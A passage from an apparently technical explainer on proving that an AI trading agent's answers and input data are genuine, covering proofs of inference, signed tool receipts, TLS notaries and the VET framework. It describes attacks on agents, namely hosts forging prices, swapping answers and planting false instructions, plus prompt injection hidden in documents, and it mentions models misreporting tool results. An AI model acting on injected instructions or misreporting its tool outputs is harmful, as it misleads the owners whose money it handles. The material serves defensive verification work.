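- *Br* = (4·17 + 1·58, 6·17 + 9·58) = (126, 624), which leaves (25, 18).
- *A*(*Br*) = (3·25 + 5·18, 2·25 + 7·18) = (165, 176), which leaves (64, 75).
- *Cr* = (42·17 + 48·58, 50·17 + 65·58) = (3498, 4620), which also leaves (64, 75).

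Now the prover changes the 48 in *C* to 49. The first entry of *Cr* grows by 58, from 64 to 122, which is 21 modulo 101. That doesn't match 64, so the verifier rejects the product. The verifier would have missed the change only if the second number in *r* had been 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance.

Changing more entries doesn't make the prover more likely to escape detection. Suppose the two entries in the first row are wrong by *d*₁ and *d*₂. The error goes unnoticed only if *d*₁*r*₁ + *d*₂*r*₂ leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 101. If *d*₂ isn't zero, then for each value of *r*₁, exactly one of the 101 possible values of *r*₂ gives that remainder. The chance that the error goes unnoticed is therefore at most 1/101.

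For large matrices, the check takes much less work than the multiplication itself. Multiplying two 5,120 by 5,120 matrices the ordinary way takes about 134 billion multiplications, and checking the result takes about 79 million.

However, the check fails if the prover knows *r* in advance. A prover who expects (17, 58) can replace the first row of *C* with (100, 31). Since 100·17 + 31·58 is again 3498, the false row passes. The prover must therefore fix *C* before anyone draws *r*.

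Using remainders creates another loophole. If the prover changes 48 to 149, the remainder modulo 101 stays the same, so no choice of *r* will expose the change. Solberg prevents this by proving bounds on the numbers at every step, so that both sides of each equation stay below *p*. For example, a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers reaches at most about 2²⁹, while *p* is about 2³¹. In one of Solberg's tests, the verifier rejected a forged proof that exploited this loophole, but accepted it once Solberg had removed the bound.

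A chance of 1 in 101 is far too high when money is at stake. Repeating the test ten times lowers it to about 1 in 10²⁰, and a larger field achieves the same with a single test. Sable draws the random numbers for this part of its proof from a field with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

### From one product to the whole network

Freivalds' check still requires the verifier to have all three matrices. In a language model, one of them holds weights that the provider may want to keep secret, and the other two hold intermediate results that the verifier never sees. The *sum-check protocol*, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, reduces checking the product to checking a few single values.

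It begins by extending each matrix to a formula that also has values outside the table. For a 2 × 2 matrix *M* with rows and columns numbered 0 and 1, the formula is

*M̃*(*s*, *t*) = (1 − *s*)(1 − *t*)*M*₀₀ + (1 − *s*)*t* *M*₀₁ + *s*(1 − *t*)*M*₁₀ + *st* *M*₁₁

At *s* = 0 and *t* = 1 it gives the entry *M*₀₁. At most other points it mixes all four entries, so changing any one of them changes the value almost everywhere. A random point (*s*, *t*) can thus do the job of the random column *r*. If *C* = *AB*, then at every point

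*C̃*(*s*, *t*) = *Ã*(*s*, 0)·*B̃*(0, *t*) + *Ã*(*s*, 1)·*B̃*(1, *t*)

Take the same matrices and let the verifier pick *s* = 4 and *t* = 6. Then *C̃*(4, 6) is 326, which leaves 23. The prover now has to show that the sum on the right is also 23, and the protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover sends the polynomial *g*(*X*) = *Ã*(4, *X*)·*B̃*(*X*, 6), which is 14 + 69*X* + 27*X*² modulo 101.
2. The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 14 + 110 = 124, which leaves 23 as required.
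3. The verifier picks a random value, say *X* = 10, and computes *g*(10), which leaves 71.
4. The prover now has to show only that *Ã*(4, 10)·*B̃*(10, 6) is 71. The true values are 38 and 63, and their product does leave 71.

If the prover had changed 48 to 49, *C̃*(4, 6) would leave 5. The genuine polynomial adds up to 23, so the prover would have to invent another that adds up to 5. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at most at two points, so at a random *X* the invented one differs from the genuine one with probability at least 99/101. The prover would then need a false value for *Ã* or *B̃* as well.

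Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 8,192 terms takes 13 rounds. With *n* rounds and polynomials of degree *d*, a false sum passes the check with probability at most *nd* divided by the size of the field.

This leaves one value from each matrix. The value of *B̃* depends on the weights, so the prover shows that it agrees with the weight commitment. The value of *Ã* depends on the output of the previous layer, so the prover has to justify it with another proof about that layer. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced this layer-by-layer method in 2008. In Sable, the prover works backwards from the answer to the prompt, where the verifier can check the last value against its own copy of the tokens. To defend a false answer, the prover therefore has to claim a false value in layer after layer, until one contradicts the weights or the prompt.

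### Lookup tables for everything else

Between matrix products, a network applies functions that are hard to write as sums and products, such as the exponential. For these, the proof system publishes a table of all permitted input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. Sable's table has about 67 million rows. Proving inference on 4,096 tokens for a model with 32 billion parameters takes about 108 billion lookups, so the verifier can't check them one by one.

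Sable combines them with a method called LogUp. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 4 and 9, and the prover looked up 4, 4 and 9. The prover reports how often it used each entry, and the verifier picks a random *Z* and compares

1/(*Z* − 4) + 1/(*Z* − 4) + 1/(*Z* − 9) with 2/(*Z* − 4) + 1/(*Z* − 9)

If the prover had used a 5, the left side would contain 1/(*Z* − 5), and no counts for the table's entries could produce a matching term on the right. The two sides would differ at almost every *Z*. To check pairs, the system first merges each input and its output into one number, using another random multiplier.

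Modulo 101, a prover could use the forbidden 5 exactly 101 times undetected, because 101/(*Z* − 5) adds 0 to the sum. Solberg's longest sequence needs about 720 billion lookups, far more than *p*, so Sable divides them into groups of at most about 1.07 billion.

The prover also uses lookups to prove that it rounded correctly. To show that 1,000 divided by 256 rounds to 4, it writes 1,000 + 128 = 4·256 + 104 and looks up 104 in a table of the numbers from 0 to 255.

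### Removing the conversation

So far the verifier has had to send random numbers at every stage. This is awkward if the owner is offline, and a third party couldn't trust a record of the exchange, because the two sides might have agreed on the numbers beforehand. Fiat and Shamir solved both problems in 1986 by having the prover compute each random number as a hash of everything it has sent so far. The prover can't know *r* before fixing *C*, because changing *C* also changes *r*.

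The prover can, however, keep trying false values of *C* until one passes. In the example with 101, this would take about a hundred attempts. Solberg calculates an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable, so even a host that tried 2⁶⁰ times would have at most about a 1 in 9 trillion chance of succeeding.

The owner verifies the finished proof using the weight commitment, the prompt and the answer. She recomputes the hashes and checks the sums and the opened parts of the commitments. She doesn't need the weights or a graphics processor. For 4,096 tokens, Sable's proof is about 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

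### Back to the ETH sale

Suppose ETH costs $2,400 and the model answers "hold", but the host wants "sell 10 ETH". The model gives every possible next token a score and, with deterministic decoding, picks the token with the highest score. Say "hold" scores 2,330 and "sell" 1,638. To prove that the model picked "sell", the prover must subtract each other token's score from the score for "sell" and find every difference in a table of small non-negative numbers. For "hold", the difference is −692. Modulo Sable's prime, this becomes 2,130,705,741, which isn't in the table.

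The host could lie about one of the scores, but the scores are a product of the last layer's numbers and the committed weights. The lie would then have to pass the sum-check for that product, followed by the checks for each earlier layer, back to the prompt.

| What the host changes | Does the proof still pass? |
|---|---|
| The answer, from "hold" to "sell 10 ETH" | No |
| The model, from the stated one to a cheaper one | No, because the weights don't match the commitment |
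| The price, from $2,400 to $1,900, when the verifier has its own copy of the request | No |
| The price, when the verifier takes the request from the host | Yes, because the model really does answer "sell" to $1,900 |
| The agent's notes, by adding a false instruction | No, if the verifier has its own copy of the full request |
| The length of the answer, by cutting off a condition | Not in Sable, but some systems accept the shorter answer |
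| The recipient's address, after a genuine "sell" | Yes, if the agent's program supplies the address after the model has answered |

The verifier thus needs a trustworthy source for the price, and whoever releases the money needs to compare the transaction with the proved answer.

Solberg tested forgeries on a small two-layer model. The verifier rejected proofs made with different weights, tokens that didn't follow from the client's random number, and every proof in which Solberg had corrupted a single message.

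Only someone who has the weights can produce a proof. If the model runs at a provider, the provider has to produce the proof, and the host passes it on. This protects the answer against tampering by the host or any relay, but only if the provider offers proofs.

### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype, on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's researchers built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a *mixture of experts*, so each token passes through only part of the network, and the prover has to work through only about 17 billion parameters per token.

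On one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Unlike Sable, FlashProve keeps the weights secret. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal a model's weights completely, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

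Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that proving still took roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needed to process the same prompts. The 110 tokens per second is also a measure of total output, not waiting time. Solberg gives 223 seconds for a batch of 24 requests, so a proof could arrive almost four minutes after the answer.

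FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, or perhaps 750 English words. An agent's instructions, notes and news articles can easily exceed that. It also works only with mixture-of-experts models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). In the main benchmark, each proof checked a single token of the answer. Checking every token took no measurable extra time. Every token should be checked when an agent moves money, because a host could change an unchecked amount or address. Solberg notes that FlashProve accepts an answer that someone has cut short.

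A more serious obstacle is that FlashProve proves an integer version of the model with deterministic decoding, while providers normally use floating-point numbers and often choose tokens partly at random. Anthropic's researchers compared 192 ordinary floating-point replies with the integer model's preferred tokens, and none matched all the way through. The integer model preferred a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If such differences were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match completely, even at the lower rate. A mismatch therefore doesn't show that anybody cheated, and a provider can't simply attach these proofs to its normal answers. An agent that answers only "sell" or "hold" would have fewer mismatches.

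An optional setting in FlashProve accepts tokens other than the integer model's first choice. Ticong warns that a reply accepted this way could still have been produced by other means. If a decision is close, "sell" and "hold" might both fall within the limits, and a host could then swap one for the other without failing the check.

The cleaner solution is to serve the integer model in the first place. Solberg wrote a program that does this for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. For a single request, it generates 27.5 tokens per second, slightly more than a standard 8-bit version on the same hardware. With 32 requests at once, it reaches 79% of that version's speed. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the integer model scored 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 88.0%, compared with 88.6%. These losses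 look tolerable for many agents, although the two models ranked the same next token highest only 86.3% of the time.

### Other proof systems

Until recently, many researchers considered such proofs impractical for large models. *TopLoc* (2025) put the time to prove a 2,000-token reply at about 23 days. In March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues still called the overhead prohibitive in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, mentioning hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, according to Infobae. FlashProve handles 110 tokens per second, so 1,000 tokens take it about nine seconds.

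Sable shows similar progress on models without FlashProve's structure. On one graphics card, it proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds and 16,384 tokens in under seven minutes. At public rental prices, the shorter proof costs 6.4 cents. Solberg compares this with zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens of a 13-billion-parameter model. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster. Part of the speedup comes from a newer graphics card, and zkLLM also does extra work to hide the weights.

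*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proves the inference of smaller models while keeping the weights private. It takes about 22 seconds on a 16-core processor for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. That is fast for a machine without a graphics processor, but GPT-2 is probably too limited for decisions such as managing its owner's money.

DeepProve proves every token the model generates for a prompt, not just a single step. *NANOZK* divides the work into separate proofs for the network's layers. A verifier must then check that each layer's proved output is the next layer's input, or a host could combine valid proofs from different runs. zkAgent extends proofs of inference to agents that call tools. It produces a single proof for the whole result and takes minutes per query.

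*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid the integer model. The provider serves its ordinary floating-point model and commits to a record of the computation. The proof covers only a random sample of steps and checks that each lies within normal rounding error. This works well against a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, because nearly every step would be wrong.

The proof is much weaker against a host that changes only a few words. At the default settings, a host can replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass, and Song explicitly excludes small output changes from the guarantee. The default uses 105 checks in each of three groups. If the checks on generated tokens fall at random, all 105 miss a single changed token in a 200-token answer about 59% of the time. A host that fails can also try again with fresh randomness. Stricter settings catch smaller changes,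 but lowering the limit on replaced tokens from a half to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Changing one token can be enough to attack an agent that moves money, so such an agent needs a proof of every step.

### Are signed receipts a better choice?

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, argues that agents shouldn't use zero-knowledge proofs of inference. (A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of its claim, so it can keep the model's weights secret.) Basu objects that these proofs take too long, need special hardware and establish the wrong thing, since a proof will still pass if the model runs correctly but confidently states something false.

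The objection that proofs take too long is partly out of date. Basu cites minutes per query for zkAgent and describes zkLLM as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Proving is now less than 100 times slower than ordinary inference for much larger models. But proofs are still too slow for an assistant that must respond within a second, or for an agent that trades on second-to-second price changes. An owner who wants to sell 10 ETH if the price falls below $2,000 can probably wait two minutes for a proof, and 6.4 cents is very little to pay on a $19,000 sale. In a fast crash, though, the price could fall much further in those two minutes.

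Basu is right that a phone or laptop can't produce these proofs. FlashProve needs a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, in a computer with about 290 GB of its own. But only the party that runs the model needs this equipment, and the owner can verify the proof on an ordinary processor. The bigger obstacle for now is that providers don't offer these proofs. Anthropic describes FlashProve in its repository as an unmaintained research artifact and has announced no plans to add it to its commercial models.

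The objection about meaning is correct, and faster provers won't change that. Basu's alternative targets one kind of falsehood, where the model misreports what its tools returned.

In Basu's system, the agent's program carries out each tool call and creates a receipt. The receipt contains hashes of the call's input and output, the time, the number of results and important facts such as names or prices. The program signs it with an HMAC, a hash that only someone with the secret key can compute. It then compares the model's statements with the receipts. If the email tool returned three messages and the model reports five, the program flags the error. On 1,800 artificial scenarios, the system caught 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of false counts, and it added less than 15 milliseconds per response. Current proofs of inference are all far slower and would not catch these errors.

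These receipts depend on the model not having the key, but the program has it and runs on the host. When the price tool returns $2,400, a hostile host can replace the figure with $1,900, hash the false output and sign the receipt with the genuine key. The model then reports $1,900, which agrees with the receipt, so the check passes. The host could also skip the check. Song rejects signed receipts from a model provider because there, too, the signer is the party under suspicion.

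Even without the key, malware that can edit stored receipts could change the recorded price or count without invalidating the signature. In the published format, the signature covers only the receipt's identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. This contradicts Basu's statement that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature. The program would notice the change only if it had kept the original output and compared it with the receipt again.

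As with transactions, keeping the key on a separate device wouldn't help here. A receipt could expose the false price only if someone outside the host, such as the exchange that reported the real price, had signed it.

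## How can a checker know that the data given to the model was real?

Exchanges and price websites normally don't sign the data they send, and that data passes through the agent's host before it reaches the model. If the host changes the data, a proof of inference can't reveal the change, as with the false price in the ETH sale.

The problem remains when a proof also covers the agent's own program. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents BAID, which runs the agent inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a proof system for ordinary programs. Each step's proof also verifies the previous one, so the host can't skip or reorder steps. But the virtual machine has no network connection, so the host has to fetch all outside data for it. The paper describes an attack in which the host intercepts the agent's call to a model or web service, replaces the response and passes the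 false version to the prover, which still produces a valid proof.

A valid proof about a committed number doesn't show that the number was real. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, calls this the source-integrity gap. In the paper's main example, a trading agent must show a risk agent that a client's order is no larger than $10 million, without revealing the amount. The trading agent commits to the amount and proves that the committed number is within the limit. The 608-byte proof takes 6.2 milliseconds to make. If the real order is $12.5 million, no valid proof exists for that number, but a dishonest agent could commit to $7 million instead and produce a valid proof.

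Gopalakrishna measures the overhead of the proofs, but not whether the system can detect false input data. The system rejected every attack in the test suite, including altered proofs, replays and weakened rules, but none involved a prover that commits to a false amount. Gopalakrishna prefers to fix this by putting the prover next to the database that holds the real order and having the database sign the commitment. This can work inside one company, but an agent's owner can't make a public price website do the same.

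### Why a saved web page proves nothing

Agents fetch most of their data over TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web connections. At the start of a connection, the server identifies itself with a certificate and a signature, and the two sides agree on a secret session key. From then on, each message carries a tag computed with that key. The client checks the tag and knows that the message came from the server, because nobody else has the key. For a third party the tag is worthless, since the client could have computed it too. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares a connection that the client recorded alone to a screenshot of a bank balance. (TLSNotary is an open-source project of the Ethereum Foundation.)

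BAID's answer to false data has this problem. The host records its connection to the service and gives the recording and the session keys to the proof system, which checks the server's certificate, the derivation of the keys and the tag on the response. Lin and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker can't alter the response without invalidating the tag is true of an attacker on the network, but not of the host, which has the key. The host can open a genuine connection to the price service, write its own response with a price of $1,900 and compute a valid tag for it, and every check will pass. TLSNotary gives the same reason why a client can't prove a connection on its own.

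Servers could solve the problem by signing their responses. Allen and colleagues mention TLS-N, a proposed TLS extension that does this, but every website would have to adopt it.

### How a web proof works

A web proof adds a witness, usually called a *notary*, to the live connection. The host and the notary each hold half of the session key, so the host can't compute a valid tag alone. DECO, a research design that Allen and colleagues describe, introduced this approach for ordinary TLS servers, and TLSNotary is a working implementation.

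The split happens when the client and server agree on the key. Normally each side picks a secret number and sends the other a value derived from it. A toy version modulo 101, where each side sends 2 raised to its secret, shows how two parties can act as one client:

- The host picks 7 and computes 2⁷, which leaves 27. The notary picks 12 and computes 2¹², which leaves 56.
- They multiply the results. 27·56 leaves 98, and the host sends 98 to the server.
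- The server picks 5 and sends back 2⁵ = 32. It computes the shared secret as 98⁵, which leaves 60.
- The host computes 32⁷, which leaves 39. The notary computes 32¹², which leaves 87.

Since 39·87 leaves 60, the host and the notary together have the server's secret, but neither has it alone. Real connections use elliptic curves and numbers far too large to guess. The rest of the protocol runs as follows:

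1. The host and the notary derive the session keys and encrypt the request through *secure two-party computation*, a method that lets two parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs. The notary doesn't see the request in readable form.
2. The server responds as it would to any client. The host commits to the exchange while the notary still withholds its half of the key, so the host can't have invented the response.
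3. The notary signs the commitment.
4. Later, the host reveals chosen parts of the exchange to a checker, for example the price but not the password for the price service. The checker compares them with the signed commitment and verifies the notary's signature and the server's certificate.

If either party stops cooperating, the connection can't continue. The server needs no changes and can't tell that a notary is involved.

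The checker should also see enough of the request to know what data the host asked for. If the price service offers historical prices, a host could request the price from a day when ETH cost $1,900 and reveal only that number. The web proof would be genuine, but the price would be for the wrong day.

The joint computation requires a lot of data. TLSNotary expected its 2025 upgrade to reduce the host's upload to about 25 MB per connection, plus 10 MB for every kilobyte sent and 40 KB for every kilobyte received. A short price request would then need around 30 MB, and a 20 KB prompt to a model would need about 225 MB. Sending a kilobyte takes 250 times as much upload as receiving one, which is a poor fit for agents because they tend to send long prompts and get short answers.

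### What a dishonest notary could do

A host and notary that collude have both halves of the key. In the toy example, they would multiply 39 by 87 to get 60, and could then write any response they liked. They don't need to contact the server, because the notary can sign an invented exchange. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) acknowledges this risk for every mode of the protocol.

An owner who is online can rule out collusion between the notary and the host by acting as the notary herself, from a computer the host doesn't control. A vault contract can't take part in a web connection, so it can only check the signature of somebody who did, using a public key that the contract's creator chose to trust. If an agent's developer also runs its notary, the developer can get the contract to accept any price.

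Grigor and colleagues describe trust in a notary as strictly weaker than trust in a TEE, which is debatable because an attacker who can bribe the notary or break into its server doesn't need to break any hardware. They assume an "honest-but-curious" notary, which may try to read the data but always follows the protocol, and they concede that a stolen signing key would undermine their guarantee.

Requiring signatures from several independent notaries makes collusion harder, since the host would have to corrupt enough of them. This works better for prices than for model answers, because each notary needs its own connection, and a model that picks words partly at random may give a different answer on each one. Another option is to split one notary's role among several parties so that none of them can sign alone. Grigor and colleagues list this as one way to run a notary, but TLSNotary wrote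 in June 2026 that it wasn't yet practical. Other projects make notaries deposit money that they lose if they cheat, although somebody has to detect the cheating first.

Users may also struggle to find a notary. Grigor and colleagues tested a public notary run by the Ethereum Foundation, but TLSNotary's *Notary Server (Deprecated)* reports that the service has shut down and that the project no longer includes notary software. TLSNotary supports only TLS 1.2, an older version of the protocol. *TLSNotary*, a roadmap from PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group that develops the project, lists work on TLS 1.3 as paused and schedules a production-ready release for the second half of 2026.

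### Relays

A notary can avoid most of the joint computation by relaying the connection. The host sends its encrypted traffic through the notary, which records everything but can't read it. The host has the full session key, but it can't replace the server's response because the notary already has the encrypted original. Afterwards, the host proves in zero knowledge that it is decrypting the recording with the right key. The proof uses the final messages of the TLS handshake, which depend on both the session's secret and everything the two sides have sent so far. The notary then checks the tags on the server's messages against the same key.

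This is much faster, but it relies on the network between the notary and the server being secure. An attacker who can redirect that traffic can insert a false response before the notary records it, and the response will carry a valid tag because the host has the key. Some websites also block requests from data centres, where a notary is likely to run. Allen and colleagues recommend the joint method when the stakes are high, and TLSNotary recommends it for financial proofs.

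Town Crier, an earlier design that Allen and colleagues describe, uses a relay inside a TEE instead of a notary. The program in the TEE connects to the website itself, so the host never holds the session key, and passes on the data with an attestation from the hardware. This adds little delay, and the program can also do calculations on the data, but the checker has to trust the hardware. The relay also reads everything in plain text, including passwords and private prompts, though this isn't a problem for a public price, which only has to be accurate.

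A TEE may depend on the host for its network connection. Gopalakrishna therefore requires the encrypted connection to end inside the TEE's protected memory, so that the host carries only data it can't read or change. The attested software must also contain the certificates it uses to recognise the source, or the host could connect the software to a fake source. Gopalakrishna specified this but didn't build it, and tested the attestation part only with a software stand-in that provides no hardware security.

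### Data already on the blockchain

A vault contract needs no witness for data on its own blockchain, because it can read its balance, its past trades or a price that another contract has stored. Outside prices reach the blockchain through services called *oracles*. In a common design, each server in a committee fetches the price independently, and a program combines the results and discards outliers. According to Allen and colleagues, this works as long as the share of dishonest members stays below a threshold, such as one third.

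With such a price, the vault can compare the oracle's $2,400 with the $1,900 in the proved request and refuse the sale. The host cannot supply the reference price. TLSNotary's *Introduction* itself recommends existing oracles over web proofs for public data. A checker outside the blockchain can use the same records with a hash-tree proof, which shows that a value is part of the blockchain's state. BAID does this to compare an agent's settings with the version its owner registered.

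However, many inputs never reach a blockchain. An oracle may publish the price of ETH, but not the news articles in the agent's prompt or the owner's private bank balance. The oracle's price may also be slightly older than the agent's, so the vault has to allow some difference between the two, and a host could exploit that margin when the price is close to $2,000.

None of these methods establishes that the source is right. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can guarantee only where data came from. Still, proof of origin can rule out some attacks on the model. In one of their examples, a loan applicant hides text in a bank statement to make the lender's model read inflated balances. If the lender accepts statements only with proof that they came from the bank's website, the applicant can't add anything. This requirement wouldn't stop prompt injection through replies on X, because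 those replies really do come from X.

### Proving a remote model's answer

An agent usually reaches its model over the same kind of connection it uses for a price service, so a web proof can cover the model call as well. If the provider's server answered "hold", the host can't produce a web proof for "sell 10 ETH". The signed exchange contains both the prompt and the answer, so the host also can't attach a genuine answer to a different prompt. The proof works even when the model's word choice is random, because it records the answer the server sent and the checker doesn't have to reproduce it.

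Unlike a proof of inference, a web proof requires nothing from the model provider, but it doesn't show which weights the provider used. The response normally includes a model name, which is only text sent by the server. If the provider ran a cheaper or compressed model under that name, the web proof would still pass. If the agent uses a router, the web proof shows only what the router sent, so it wouldn't reveal whether the router had rewritten the answer.

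Primus Labs' *Verifiable AI Agent Execution*, a vendor's account, proposes a web proof for each important call an agent makes. A contract or verification service then checks the proofs against a policy, such as "query the price oracle before any trade". This check would also expose a host that trades without querying the price.

### How VET combines the proofs

Separate proofs of the data and the model's answer aren't enough if the host can mix them. It could pair a genuine price of $2,400 with a genuine answer to a prompt that gave the price as $1,900. VET, the framework by Grigor and colleagues, therefore defines what makes a complete run authentic.

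An agent in VET consists of a core, which is the model, and a set of tools. At each step the core receives the transcript so far, *h*, and returns some text *y* and a set of tool calls *T*. A tool *t* takes an input *x* and returns a result *r*, which goes into the transcript for the next step. The record of all steps is the execution trace *τ*. The *language of authentic outputs* of an agent *A* is then

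*L*(*A*) = { *m* : *A* has a valid trace *τ* in which *m* is a text from the core or an input to a tool }

Tool inputs count because that is where the orders are. "Sell 10 ETH" reaches the exchange as the input to a trading tool.

Each component needs its own proof system for one relation:

- for a tool, all pairs (*x*, *r*) with *r* = tool(*x*)
- for the core, all pairs (*h*, (*y*, *T*)) with (*y*, *T*) = Core(*h*)

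The checker verifies one proof for each call, then checks that the proofs are consistent with each other. In the ETH sale, the price tool's proof shows a price of $2,400. If the prompt in the model's proof contains $1,900, the checker rejects the trace as inconsistent. If the prompt contains $2,400 and the model answers "hold", the checker rejects an order to sell because the trace doesn't contain one. A false note inserted between two steps would also make the trace inconsistent, if the trace goes back far enough to show what the agent's notes contained before.

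The checker learns which proofs to expect from the *Agent Identity Document* (AID). It describes the core and every tool, and for each of them it gives the information needed to verify a proof:

AID = ((core, *V*_core), {(*t*, *V*ₜ) for every tool *t*})

ID(*A*) = hash(AID)

The paper's sample document lists GPT-4o at OpenAI's web address as the core, TLSNotary as the proof system, and a particular notary's public key. The price feed is CoinGecko, a website for cryptocurrency prices, with a committee of seven to confirm the data. The document also contains hashes of two small programs for each component. One builds the web request from the agent's text, and the other extracts the result from the response. The checker confirms that the request and result are consistent with these programs, so the host can't substitute a request for last month's price or report "sell" when the answer was "hold".

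Any change to the document changes the agent's ID, so the host can't switch to its own notary unnoticed. But a dishonest developer can name a notary they control in the original document, and that document's hash is just as valid. Anyone who relies on the ID has to read the document and decide whether to trust its notary, oracle and providers.

### Why the weakest component decides

VET's composition theorem states that if every component's proof system is complete and sound against its own class of attackers, the whole is complete and sound against

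Adv(*A*) = Adv(core) ∩ Adv(*t*₁) ∩ Adv(*t*₂) ∩ …

Here Adv(*t*₁) is the class of attackers that the first tool's proof system resists, and likewise for the other tools. For the proof, suppose the checker accepts an output that isn't in *L*(*A*). The checker has confirmed that the steps fit together, so at least one of them must be false. That false step had a valid proof, so the attacker forged a proof for one component.

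A single forgery is therefore enough to compromise the agent, which resists only attackers that all its components resist. Suppose a notary vouches for the model's answer and a committee of seven vouches for the price. An attacker who corrupts enough of the committee can supply a false price, even if the notary is honest. The notary will then correctly certify the model's answer to that price, so stronger protection for the model wouldn't help.

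The number of steps matters much less. If an attacker has a chance of at most *ε* of forging any one proof, the chance of forging at least one of *n* is at most *nε*. With 32 steps and *ε* = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, this bound is 2⁻⁹⁵, which is still negligible.

The theorem also can't make up for a wrong assumption about a component. VET assumes that services are honest, so a false price from CoinGecko counts as a correct result. The proofs don't establish when a run took place either, so a host can present an old run as current.

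### What the proofs cost in time

Grigor and colleagues measured how much delay web proofs add to calls to five models. They used a cloud computer with four virtual processors and 16 GB of memory, and ran their own notary about 5 milliseconds away. Each new request was 500 bytes and each response was 1 KB. They compared a direct call, a call through a TEE relay and a call with a notary. For the notary, they reported results for the first and 32nd messages of a conversation.

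| Model | Direct | TEE relay | Notary, message 1 | Notary, message 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s (3.35×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s (3.67×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s (1.93×) |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s (7.89×) |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s (6.70×) |

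The multiples in brackets compare the 32nd message with a direct call. Grigor and colleagues say the overhead is typically below 3×, but at message 32 four of the five models exceed that. The multiples may overstate the overhead, because each direct call was a single message without 31 earlier ones attached.

Measured in seconds, the added delay differs much less between models. The notary adds between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds to the first message and between 4.3 and 5.2 seconds to the 32nd. The delay depends mainly on the amount of text, not on the size of the model. Every request to a model repeats the whole conversation, so by message 32 the host is sending roughly 47 KB. The notary accepted at most 64 KB in each direction. Summarising old messages would shorten a long conversation, but an agent that puts several long articles in its prompt could reach the limit with its first message.

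The good performance comes partly from how the researchers set up the connections. A notarised connection's capacity must be fixed in advance, and a larger capacity takes longer to prepare. Their first version used one connection for the whole conversation, which took 9.8 seconds to prepare for six messages and couldn't handle more. The improved version opens a new connection for each message and prepares it while the previous message is in progress, which cuts the initial wait to about 1.5 seconds.

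They also ran the notary inside a TEE, so that an attacker would have to break the hardware to take it over. This raised the total time for 32 messages from 136 to 152 seconds, or about 12%. The extra time seems worthwhile for an agent that makes a few large trades a day, especially if its notary is a single company.

### VeriTrade

To test VET on a complete agent, Grigor and colleagues built VeriTrade, which trades cryptocurrency on the exchange CoW Swap. VeriTrade reads prices from CoinGecko and betting odds from the prediction market Polymarket, then asks Claude Haiku 4.5 what to do. Each decision comes with an execution trace that anyone can check on a simple web page. The traces are meant for auditing trades, so they can expose tampering but don't by themselves stop an altered trade.

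In tests of 20 runs each, a decision took 4.20 seconds on average when a TEE relay proved the model call and 5.80 seconds when a web proof did, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 seconds in both cases. The extra 1.6 seconds hardly matters for an agent that trades periodically. The system uses web proofs for the model call because the prompts may be private and each request contains the password for Anthropic's service. It uses the faster TEE relay for the market data, which is public.

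This choice makes sense for privacy, but the composition theorem applies to VeriTrade too. An attacker who can forge the relay's attestation can report a price of $1,900 for ETH, and Claude's genuine answer to that price will come with a valid web proof.

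## Does trusted hardware help when the attacker controls the machine?

VeriTrade's relay for market data runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The host can start and stop a program in a TEE but can't read or change its memory. An owner can also put the model or the whole agent in a TEE. The program then runs as ordinary code, so it doesn't need an integer version of the model or a notary. The main extra work is encrypting and decrypting memory.

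Intel's SGX protects single programs. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole *virtual machines*, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems. Large models usually run on graphics processors, and Nvidia sells some with a similar mode.

### How attested inference works

An owner far away can't see whether a TEE exists or what runs in it. *Attestation* is the signed evidence that tells her. Suppose the model that decides on the ETH sale runs in a TEE on a rented server:

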